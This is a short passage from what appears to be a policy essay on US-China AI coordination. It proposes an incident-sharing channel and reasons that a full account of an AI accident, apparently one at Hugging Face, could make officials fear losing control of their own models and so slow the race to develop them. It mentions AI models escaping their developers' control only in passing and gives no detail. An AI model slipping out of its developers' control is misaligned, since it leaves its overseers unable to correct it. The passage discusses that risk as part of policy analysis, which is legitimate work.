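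The incident channel could be useful sooner because it needs no inspectors. If Washington gave Beijing a full account of an accident like the one at Hugging Face, Chinese officials might worry more about losing control of their own models. In the Leuven model, that worry stops a laggard from sprinting when the leader slows down.
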